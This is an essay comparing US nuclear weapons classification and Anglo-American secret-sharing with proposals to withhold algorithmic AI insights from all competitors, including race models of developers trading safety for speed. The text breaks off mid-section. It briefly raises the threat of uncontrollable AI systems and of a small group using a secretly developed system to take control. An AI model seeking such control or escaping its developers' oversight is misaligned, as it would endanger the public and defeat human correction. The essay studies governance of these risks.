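# Keeping Knowledge from Adversaries or from All Competitors: Weapons Classification and AI Restraint

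## How weapons classification decides who may know

Through classification, a government marks information as secret and restricts it to approved people. The United States built its nuclear classification system during the Second World War and wrote it into law in 1946, to keep other states from learning how to make an atomic bomb. Some people who fear that artificial intelligence is advancing too fast now look to that system for ways to stop risky AI knowledge from spreading. They face a wider problem than its designers did, because allied laboratories, domestic rivals and well-meaning developers can also race to advance AI.

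Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. The method is an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the US research organisation RAND, reports that the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. By that measure, the laboratory's method is equivalent to about eight months of progress by the whole field. The laboratory's effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, has doubled without any new chips. The method may also be simple enough to explain in a single conversation.

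Asked who should not learn of the method, a defence ministry would probably name the laboratories of a hostile state, and the company's lawyers would name its commercial rivals. Someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast would add allied laboratories, university groups and conscientious start-ups that would put the method into their next models within weeks.

These answers serve two aims. Denial to adversaries keeps knowledge from hostile parties while sharing it inside a trusted group. Withholding from all competitors keeps it from anyone, friendly or not, who could use it to build more capable AI sooner. People who favour withholding usually want restraint, which is deliberately slowing or limiting the development of more capable AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether society gains more from spreading such insights or from controlling them.

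Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the general term for what both aims try to prevent. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. In an enemy hazard, a foe learns something that makes it stronger and more threatening, and the natural remedy is to deny the information to adversaries. In a development hazard, progress in a field gives people new capabilities that lead to harm regardless of rivalries, which is the reason to withhold information from everyone. In a competitiveness hazard, a rival who wishes nobody any harm learns something and takes the job or the market. A firm that hides its method for commercial reasons may keep it from the same people as a firm that wants to slow the field, but the two differ in how they decide whether to use the method themselves.

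### What the law makes secret

The US nuclear system is the fullest working example of denying knowledge to adversaries. Congress founded it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of information called Restricted Data. Since a new Act replaced that law in 1954, the category has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy.

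Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains why the category is so broad. An early draft of the 1946 bill left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information", but nobody could find the line between the two. One witness warned senators that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". While Congress was deliberating, news broke of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada, and the final Act controlled nearly everything.

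Most government secrets become secret when an official decides that they meet certain criteria. Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is instead "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private person with no government ties. Officials can later release it or move it to another category. One such category, confusingly named Formerly Restricted Data, mainly holds facts about the military use of nuclear weapons. These facts are still secret, but soldiers can see them with an ordinary military clearance.

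Restricted Data is defined by subject matter, without reference to any particular enemy. Formally, then, everyone is excluded until officials grant them access.

### Who gets a clearance

A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with secrets of a given level. For Restricted Data, investigators first report on the person's character, associations and loyalty. The responsible agency, once the Atomic Energy Commission and now mainly the Department of Energy, must then determine that giving the person access will not endanger the country. Full access to classified data required a "Q" clearance. Under the 1954 Act the Commission added an "L" clearance, which gave access only to atomic information marked Confidential, which ranks below Secret and Top Secret.

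The practice began with scientists trying to show the military that they could be trusted. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up the National Defense Research Committee so that civilian scientists could work on weapons. Many officers doubted that professors could keep secrets, so the committee's members swore an oath of allegiance and required one from their staff, had chief investigators sign secrecy pledges, and asked the Army or Navy to clear key employees.

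Bush himself sometimes used a clearance to quiet people who already knew too much, rather than to reward trustworthiness. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* includes a letter in which Bush overrode a Navy veto on security grounds. The press and the scientific journals had already speculated about uranium, and excluding a doubtful physicist would not make him forget what he knew. Bush preferred to bring such people in, under oath and observation. He thought that if practical results came near, it might be wise to do this with "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the background.

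### Need-to-know and compartments

Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance may see a secret only if the job requires it. The rules of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, are quoted by Quist. They allowed people information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and then only as much as they needed. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, put the rule more generously in a filmed interview (Groves and Freed, 1963), saying that nobody was to know more than the work required, but each worker must know everything that it did require. By Groves's count, more than 600,000 people worked on the project, with a peak of nearly 150,000 at one time.

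A compartment is a group of secrets open only to named people, even among those with security clearances. General Groves's staff extended the idea to objects. They had some equipment made in one place and assembled in another, split up the blueprints of production plants, and spread orders for raw materials over many suppliers so that none could guess the purpose. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Even the laboratories at Los Alamos and Chicago exchanged results under written protocols.

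Civilian scientists started compartmentalization, though Groves later got most of the blame for it. The research committee of 1940 adopted it before the Army took over, largely to win the confidence of the armed services. Groves kept it, and not only to guard against spies. He testified in 1954 that if he had shown his leading scientists the whole project, "they would never do their own job", because too much of it would have interested them. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled that secrecy also helped by keeping other officials from interfering with the command.

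### How a secret stops being secret

Officials apply a different test depending on who would receive the information. Quist sets out the wording of the 1954 Act.

| Who would receive Restricted Data | What officials must find |
|---|---|
| An employee of the agency or its contractors | Access "will not endanger the common defense and security" |
| Another nation | Sharing "will not constitute an unreasonable risk" to the common defense and security |
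| The public | Publication is possible "without undue risk" to the common defense and security |

All these tests measure danger to the United States, and none measures how much faster the recipient will work afterwards. Elsewhere in the law, Congress treats speed as a benefit. In the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, it encourages the spread of atomic information because the free exchange of ideas is "essential to scientific and industrial progress".

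The test for publication has loosened over time. In 1946 the Commission could release data only if doing so would not adversely affect national security. The later "undue risk" standard left room for judgement, and the 1954 Act added a duty to keep reviewing what could be released. Under regulations issued in 1998, information in fourteen listed areas is presumed unclassified and information in six others is presumed classified, unless specific criteria indicate otherwise. Officials must also declassify information when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

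Reviewing documents for release is slow. At an Oak Ridge uranium plant in 1988 and 1989, reviewers spent an average of 17 minutes on each of 342 documents, plus more time on paperwork for each one they released. How much is released also depends heavily on who is in charge. According to a Federation of American Scientists review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Hazel O'Leary, Energy Secretary from 1993 to 1997, quickly released a full list of US nuclear tests and the size of the plutonium stockpile. Her successors could not make those facts secret again, but they did not continue her approach.

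### Britain let in, shut out and let in again

Britain's treatment shows how the circle of trusted parties widens and narrows when nobody doubts that the other party is a friend.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, joining the American project with the British one, code-named Tube Alloys. The two countries agreed to share because pooling their "brains and resources" would get them the bomb sooner, according to the preamble reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Neither would tell a third party anything without the other's consent. Need-to-know still applied between the partners. Members of a joint policy committee and their immediate advisers could discuss everything, and researchers could talk to their counterparts in the same section of the work. The committee had to approve arrangements case by case for sharing information about the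 design and running of large plants.

In one clause, Churchill disclaimed any interest in the industrial and commercial side beyond what the American president considered fair. Even in the middle of the war, the United States was guarding against its closest partner as a future business rival.

At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both chose to end it. In the same note, published as Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they ordered enquiries into the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians", who were then their allies in the war.

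The partnership began to fail within months of victory. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, recounted the dispute in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and wanted American know-how for them. US officials hesitated to help put such plants in a country so exposed in any future war, and did not want to disturb United Nations talks on international control. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own wartime atomic work and had earned the information. Truman answered that the promised cooperation covered basic science and had never included plant designs.

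Negotiations in the joint committee broke down in the spring of 1946, and the Atomic Energy Act became law that August. On Arneson's chronology, the Act made law of a refusal to share information with Britain that was already under way, although the Act is usually said to have cut Britain off. It also made the refusal much harder to undo. Under the purposes listed in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), even industrial information was not to be shared until someone devised "effective and enforceable safeguards" against military use. Years later Arneson still called the Act "the inhibiting factor" in the exchange.

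The Americans resumed negotiations in late 1947 because they needed uranium ore. Under an interim deal, each country took half of the new supply, which left Britain with more than it could use while the American programme ran short. The settlement of January 1948 gave the United States most of the ore and allowed the two countries to exchange information in nine agreed areas, which Washington interpreted more narrowly than London wanted. It also ended the Quebec Agreement. Churchill later explained in Parliament that he had been unable to reveal that agreement to the House when he signed it (Hansard, 1954), so British legislators had not known the terms on which their country gained access to atomic secrets.

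Congress loosened the rules in 1951 and again in 1954, chiefly to let friendly countries build reactors, with safeguards against diversion to weapons. Exchange with Britain on weapons resumed with the Mutual Defense Agreement of 1958. Under current law, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the United States may exchange weapons data of this kind only with a nation that has made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons on its own. Britain had exploded a bomb in 1952. Sharing under this rule adds few new bomb-makers to the world because the ally has already worked out most of the secrets, but the ally must first repeat work the United States has already done.

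The arrangement has lasted since 1958 and has had ten amendments, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), which describes it as the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has with any country. It covers atomic weapons, nuclear threat reduction and naval propulsion. The White House (2024) told Congress that the latest amendment removed the last remaining expiry date.

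Britain was a close ally throughout, but its access changed with what it could offer (scientists in 1943, ore in 1948) and with how much it already knew. Classification can exclude an ally for years, but Britain still built a bomb.

### What secrecy cost the insiders

Scientists objected to compartments from early on, mainly because they thought compartments were delaying the bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that Americans should have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, but compartments had kept the necessary facts apart. British scientists, who worked without compartments, reached that conclusion and passed it to Washington in mid-1941. Szilard believed that without the delay, the United States would most likely have had the bomb before the invasion of Europe.

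He also described how people got around the rules. Men from other sites would drop into his office and tell him things he had no permission to know, asking only that he not reveal them as the source. He said at least two scientists broke the compartment rules to tell Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, about a Navy method of enriching uranium. An Army representative later credited the resulting plant with shortening the war by a week.

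Szilard was a party to the quarrel, and his claim about the invasion is a guess about what might have happened. He also oversimplified the enrichment story. Quist notes that Groves had known of the Navy's pilot plant since December 1942, so ignorance at the top cannot explain the whole delay. A much-repeated story about safety also calls for caution. Staff at an Oak Ridge plant had already allowed for the risk of an accidental chain reaction in their design, although the chemist Harold Urey testified that workers there learned of the risk only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. Later measurements showed that the plant's original equipment would have been safe.

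The people who ran the system conceded the general point, though. The secretary of the wartime research committee wrote afterwards that compartments "can be carried too far" and probably had been. Groves told senators in 1946 that scientists do better work when they know more about their own and neighbouring fields, but that military security had taken priority. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where senior scientists could discuss work across compartments, though only within the laboratory.

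That exception helps explain why the project succeeded despite its rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* points out that most of the best nuclear physicists and chemists in the allied countries worked on the project, so those best able to use information could still share it. Few later programmes had that advantage. The same text lists the usual drawbacks of secret science: teams repeat each other's work, too few qualified people check the results, and good researchers go elsewhere.

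After the war ended in 1945, a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman advised the government on what information to release. It saw good reasons for close control if another war was likely within five or ten years, but thought the same control would weaken the country "disastrously" over twenty. Bush also believed that future strength depended on scientific advances, which would come faster if knowledge spread. The main caution came ten years later, when the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned that a country would find it very hard to stay ahead if its adversary learned everything it knew and it learned nothing in return.

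### What the system takes for granted

Denial to adversaries works only if officials can name the hostile users in advance. In 1942 this looked easy, but Groves went well beyond the declared enemies. He told Freed that he had guarded the secrets from Germany and Japan and also from Russia, which "meant generally protecting it from every other nation". Part of his reason, unrelated to hostility, was that the American public had paid for the work, so it was not his to give away. He could still draw the line at a national border, because a bomb took factories that only a government could afford. In contrast, a private company in the same country can immediately use a training method that halves the need for computing power.

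In models of technology races, enmity is how much a team loses when a rival wins safely instead of the team itself. American enmity was close to the maximum towards Nazi Germany and low towards Britain, so wartime secrecy was stricter towards Germany. Someone who wants restraint in AI would decide whom to keep knowledge from by how soon each party could use it to build a more capable system. A friendly laboratory with plenty of chips would be among the first excluded.

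Clearances are based on the assumption that loyalty predicts safe use. This was reasonable for the bomb, because the aim was to keep the secret from foreign powers, and a loyal person would not hand it over. The assumption failed when investigators misjudged someone's loyalty, as they did with the Soviet spies inside the project. An investigation into character and associations is much less informative about an AI engineer, who may be loyal to both employer and country and still do what advocates of restraint fear by doing the job well.

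Weapons classification assumes that people with access to the secrets should work faster, and this is the assumption that matters most for AI. Wartime secrecy protected a programme that existed to win a race. The Quebec Agreement brought Britain in to speed up the work. Groves understood his orders as being to end the war sooner, and he called military surprise the major purpose of the secrecy, which makes sense only for a weapon that someone intends to finish and use. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission began issuing permits that let American companies use Restricted Data in their own business to develop nuclear power. Szilard and Groves agreed on little else, but both judged compartmentalization by how soon the bomb would be ready. An advocate of restraint would count the lost months in Szilard's testimony as a gain.

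Bostrom gives a reason, based on national security alone, to doubt that insiders should always hurry. If a country has a comfortable lead over its rivals, measured in time, and secrets leak faster as the gap grows, new inventions may only bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. If the technology has a ceiling, racing towards it also brings forward the day when everyone else catches up. A country in this position does best to advance at the slowest pace that keeps its lead acceptable. By this reasoning, a country already supreme in conventional arms could end up worse off by inventing the fission bomb long before its enemies were able to. The leaders of the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb and did not believe they had time to spare. Even if they had, their security rules would have done little to slow the work, because a need-to-know rule limits who may read a report but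 not how fast those readers may act on it.

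## Why knowledge that speeds up AI can do harm in friendly hands

The leaders of the Manhattan Project used secrecy to try to keep the bomb from people who might use it against the United States. People who would withhold algorithmic insights from all competitors worry that sharing them could do harm even if no recipient is hostile. They argue that an insight raises the recipient's effective compute, so the recipient reaches dangerous capabilities sooner, closes in on the leading developer, or both. Either way, they say, developers have less time to learn how to make dangerously capable systems safe before somebody builds one.

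No step in this argument requires anyone to intend harm. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), distinguish misuse, in which someone instructs an AI system to do damage, from accidents, in which a laboratory builds a powerful system without knowing how to control it. Keeping knowledge from adversaries helps mainly against misuse. A well-meaning laboratory can still cause an accident, and is more likely to if it is in a hurry. The argument depends on every step, though, and each has weaknesses.

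### What the recipient gains

Unlike a finished model, which a thief can run the same day, a training method is of no use until someone trains a model with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore say that an insight's value depends on the recipient's chips, data and engineers. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A group that had obtained this technique before its inventors published it would have had no new model to use, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

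A hostile group without many chips can do little with a training recipe except sell it, which gives a defence ministry some reassurance. This doesn't reassure advocates of restraint, because the recipients best equipped to use an insight are other leading laboratories, several of which are American or allied.

The gain may also grow with the size of the recipient's computers. Anson Ho's essay for the research group Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. In training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power for the same performance. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, it needed 26 times less. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the transformer would need more than 20,000 times less, but Ho warns that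 the largest experiments stopped at 10¹⁸.

Ho's essay also gives two reasons to doubt this link. Much of the measured progress may come from better training data, which is bulkier than an idea and harder to pass on in conversation. And most of the gain in the experiments came from the move to transformers and from Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Other innovations added very little. So withholding an innovation would barely slow anyone unless it was one of the rare large ones, which could matter for years.

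Researchers at Google and its laboratory DeepMind discovered these two major insights and published both, so the insights spread without espionage. Wasil and colleagues think the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

### How a gain becomes a shorter lead

A shared insight probably does little to speed up the field as a whole. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) expected small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, and Wasil and colleagues expect secrecy to delay advanced AI only slightly. Bostrom found a larger effect on how close the race is. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier.

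This effect can be expressed in months with an example whose developers are imaginary but whose growth rates come from research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods multiply effective compute by about three each year, while the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold. The two effects multiply, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year and doubles about every three months (log 2 ÷ log 15 of a year).

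Suppose the leading laboratory has an ally six months behind it and an adversary twelve months behind. Only the leader has a method that doubles effective compute. At this rate of growth, effective compute increases by a factor of about 3.9 in six months. If the leader shares the method, the ally makes up a factor of 2, and the remaining factor of 1.9 leaves it about three months behind. The adversary has learned nothing and is still twelve months behind.

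An official who aims only to keep knowledge from the adversary, and doesn't count anyone else as a competitor, would miss that the leader has given up half its margin over its nearest competitor.

The example exaggerates the loss by assuming that the ally can apply the method at once and has found nothing equivalent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks before others catch up. If the ally would have found the method itself a month later, sharing it narrows the gap only a month sooner. The example also assumes that the ally keeps the secret. If the adversary steals the method from the ally, the leader's margin over the adversary falls from twelve months to nine.

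The growth rates are uncertain too. The threefold figure for better methods comes from the eight-month halving time, which Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also arrived at about threefold a year, by taking the fall in the price of running open models and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Ho's more recent best guess, which counts better data and the training after a model's first stage, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

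Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is only a rough guide to the amount of computing used for training, because a dollar buys more computing each year and much of the computing goes to serving customers. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses threefold growth in both computing power and efficiency as an example.

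| Assumed yearly growth in effective compute | Worth of one doubling | Lead over the ally after sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 9x (3x methods, 3x computing power; Anthropic's example) | 3.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 15x (3x methods, 5x computing power; Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) | 3.1 months | 2.9 months |
| 50x (10x methods, Epoch AI's best guess; 5x computing power) | 2.1 months | 3.9 months |
| 250x (50x methods, the top of Epoch AI's range; 5x computing power) | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |

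The lead over the adversary stays at twelve months in every row, while the lead over the ally shrinks by a quarter to nearly two thirds. When growth is faster, a doubling is worth fewer months, but each remaining month of the lead represents more progress.

A much higher estimate gives a reason to doubt that withholding knowledge achieves much. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability halves about every two months. If the computing power followers need falls that quickly, a leader's advantage shrinks no matter what it withholds.

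### Whether developers spend a lead on safety

Bostrom explains why a lead matters. Suppose that a way of controlling an advanced system takes six months to design, install and test, and that developers can start only once the rest of the system works. In a close race, a team that pauses for those six months may lose its lead to a less careful one. The leader in the worked example has just enough of a lead to pause if it keeps its method for speeding up AI to itself. If it shared the method, its ally would overtake it halfway through the pause, though the adversary would still be far behind.

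Safety measures may also reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If that counts as a hundredfold loss of effective compute, the leading developer would need to be about twenty months ahead to absorb it, with effective compute growing fifteenfold a year. No developer in the example is that far ahead of any other.

Having more competitors increases the danger even if most of them are careful. Wasil and colleagues point out that if 90% of groups are highly safety-conscious, the remaining 10% may be the most likely to build and release powerful models. Suppose each developer near the frontier has an independent 5% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty.

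Anthropic's written policy makes delay depend on its lead over competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Any competitor can end the delay by narrowing that lead, whatever its nationality or motives, so giving an insight to a friendly laboratory could end it too.

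The same policy gives some weight to how competitors behave. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every frontier competitor can show it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it must. By this rule, a careful competitor does less harm than a careless one, even if the careless one is an ally. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. These are one company's stated intentions, and no rule obliges other developers to use a lead in the same way, so they could as easily use it to make a profit or get further ahead.

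In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A second essay by Amodei proposed a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A limit that bound everyone would weaken the case for withholding knowledge that speeds up AI, because a developer could then stop for safety work without falling behind.

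### Which knowledge to publish

Openness covers several kinds of knowledge, and Bostrom reached a different verdict on each.

Science and source code are the hardest cases. Publishing them brings near-term economic benefits, but close to the arrival of advanced AI it tightens the race and removes the option of pausing. Bostrom allowed an exception for early work, since anything released long before that point would probably have spread anyway. A laboratory could then publish its early work and stop later, but outsiders would have little reason to trust its promise to share the eventual benefits. The exception has become harder to claim since 2017. According to the employees' statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

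Bostrom considered openness about safety methods "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outside critics help more with safety than with abilities, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, where the feedback is plainer. The condition about not revealing too much else matters a great deal in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models both better behaved and more useful, so a laboratory that publishes such a method for safety's sake also helps its competitors build better products.

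Bostrom generally welcomed openness about goals, values and governance. It helps projects whose aims many people share, and it can build trust. Developers who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. He saw mixed effects from openness about capabilities, which helps society prepare but may also intensify the race.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, drew a similar line between technical information and strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. Krakovna thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from a paper. This ranking makes sense if the worry is that someone will run a dangerous system, but it is less convincing if the worry is acceleration, because a competent rival laboratory can write its own code and reuse a good idea in later models.

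Some people accept all this reasoning and still want knowledge to spread. Bostrom observed that nearly 1% of the human population dies each year. If advanced AI could greatly reduce that rate, someone who gives people alive today much more weight than future generations has a strong reason to want it soon, while someone who weighs all generations equally has more reason to accept delay in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe.

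### The case for sharing more widely

The people most worried about China also start from the value of a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the resulting systems. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* calls for much better protection of trained models and algorithmic secrets. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. On this view, knowledge is already leaking to the recipient least likely to use it with care, and secrecy between friends distracts from stopping the leak. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also warns that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

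Aschenbrenner's version has an answer to the worked example. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, predicts that the US government will take charge, the leading laboratories will merge and democracies will form a coalition. Allies inside a single project are no longer competitors, so only the twelve-month lead over the adversary matters.

That answer depends on the merger. While friendly laboratories compete, none of them can use the full twelve-month lead, because a leader that pauses for more than three months falls behind its ally. The argument also depends on whoever runs the merged project using the lead to work on safety. A government that values the technology for its military power may prefer to extend its lead, just as the Manhattan Project's leaders kept hurrying because they feared a German bomb. The lead must also last, which will be difficult because foreign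 spies have already penetrated the laboratories.

Others would share knowledge with a responsible ally because the leading developer is careless. A long lead protects nobody if the developer that holds it will not use the time for safety work. Wasil and colleagues, who generally favour withholding, concede that their case depends on the leading developers being relatively responsible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies should prepare for advanced AI, recommends empowering responsible actors. A careful developer that overtook a careless one might use the months it gained for safety work.

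But the leader usually holds the insight, and a careless leader has little reason to share it with a more careful rival. The argument applies better to third parties, such as a university group deciding whom to tell. Even then, sharing a modest insight could backfire. If the group gave a new doubling to the ally alone, the ally would still be three months behind, and the careless leader would now have a close competitor. The ally would need nearly two doublings to catch up.

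Sharing on these grounds also assumes that a responsible developer will stay responsible in a close race. Anthropic's history gives some reason to doubt this. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company replaced this with commitments that depend partly on its competitors, reasoning that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic insider who pushed for the change notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise its promises if others did not make similar ones. The change may well have been wise, but it shows how much competitors can affect what a safety-minded company will promise.

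The argument for spreading AI widely is that anyone with a large lead might use it to take control rather than to make AI safe. Elon Musk said in 2015, when OpenAI was starting, that the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI. Secrecy makes this danger harder to see. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) predicts that the first system to match the best humans at all mental tasks will by default stay secret for some months, known only to a few teams, company leaders and security staff. A long pause looks much less attractive if nobody outside can tell what the developer is doing with it.

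Advocates of diffusion must assume that a leader is more likely to abuse its lead than to use it to improve safety, and that many developers with similar systems would hold one another in check. Bostrom doubted the second assumption. Systems built from the same published methods may share a flaw and fail together, and a balance between them may not last.

Openness may not even stop power from concentrating in a few hands. Bostrom offered a deliberately simple model in which building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas. A lone researcher finds each idea in time with probability *p*, and a large group does so with a higher probability *q*. If everyone works in secret, each must find all *k* ideas, and the large group is (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to succeed. With *q* at 50%, *p* at 10% and five ideas, the large group is 3,125 times as likely to succeed. If everyone publishes until only one idea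 is missing, it is only five times as likely. A small group with enough computing power then has a real chance of finding the last idea and taking control of the future. If the scarce resource is computing power rather than ideas, openness favours the governments and companies that can already afford it.

Forethought wants many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to frontier AI as a guard against concentrated power. A company can provide that access without revealing how it trained the model. Developers can still reproduce some of the model's capabilities by training a new model on its outputs. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power used to train that model.

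## What competitors learn about each other's progress

A laboratory that sells access to a model shows everybody how well the model works, but it can still hide how it trained the model. A competitor that learns how to build something (knowledge of method) gains effective compute. Learning how far a rival has got (knowledge of standing) doesn't improve anyone's models, but it can change how much risk developers will take to stay ahead.

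Weapons secrecy usually hid a country's progress along with its designs. The Manhattan Project kept its very existence secret, and the size of the American plutonium stockpile stayed secret until the 1990s. Not knowing a rival's progress had its own drawback, because American leaders hurried for fear of a German bomb that never came. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) quote Albert Einstein's remark, printed in *Newsweek* in 1947, that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail.

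People who want restraint in AI have another reason to care about how far each developer has got. Developers can hardly agree to stop at a certain level of capability if none of them will reveal what level its own systems have reached.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and dropping all of them raises its score as much as one extra unit of capability would. If µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

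The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model under three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own (private information); or every team knows everyone's (public information). They thought the first condition was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

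### Two rivals who can see each other

The result takes a few lines to derive for two teams with public information. *D* is the gap in capability between the teams, and *s* is the safety level the leader has chosen.

To overtake, the follower must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so its own safety must fall just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its AI would be safe with probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*). It is content to stay behind as long as

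*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to at most *D*/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake. If *D* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues also give *D*/*e* for the leader's safety.

| Gap in capability (*D*) | Risk with a hostile rival (*e* = 1) | Risk with a friendlier rival (*e* = 0.5) |
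|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 70% |

A friendlier rival makes the race safer at every gap, but a smaller gap can cancel the benefit. A leader 0.6 ahead of a hostile rival runs the same 40% risk as a leader 0.3 ahead of a friendlier one. If the gap shrinks to nothing, even slight enmity is enough to make the leader take no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, by merging, or by sharing technologies and discoveries. But sharing a method with a team that is behind also narrows the gap. Under the formula, sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. In the earlier example, a leader gave its ally a new training method, and its six-month lead shrank to about three months. If months of lead correspond to capability in the model, sharing the method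 would have to halve the enmity between them just to keep the danger the same. A full merger avoids this problem because it removes a competitor.

### When teams cannot see each other

A team that knows only its own capability has to choose its precautions without knowing how far ahead or behind it is. When two teams compete, each sets its safety at *c*/(*e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *c* is its own capability, so stronger teams are more careful.

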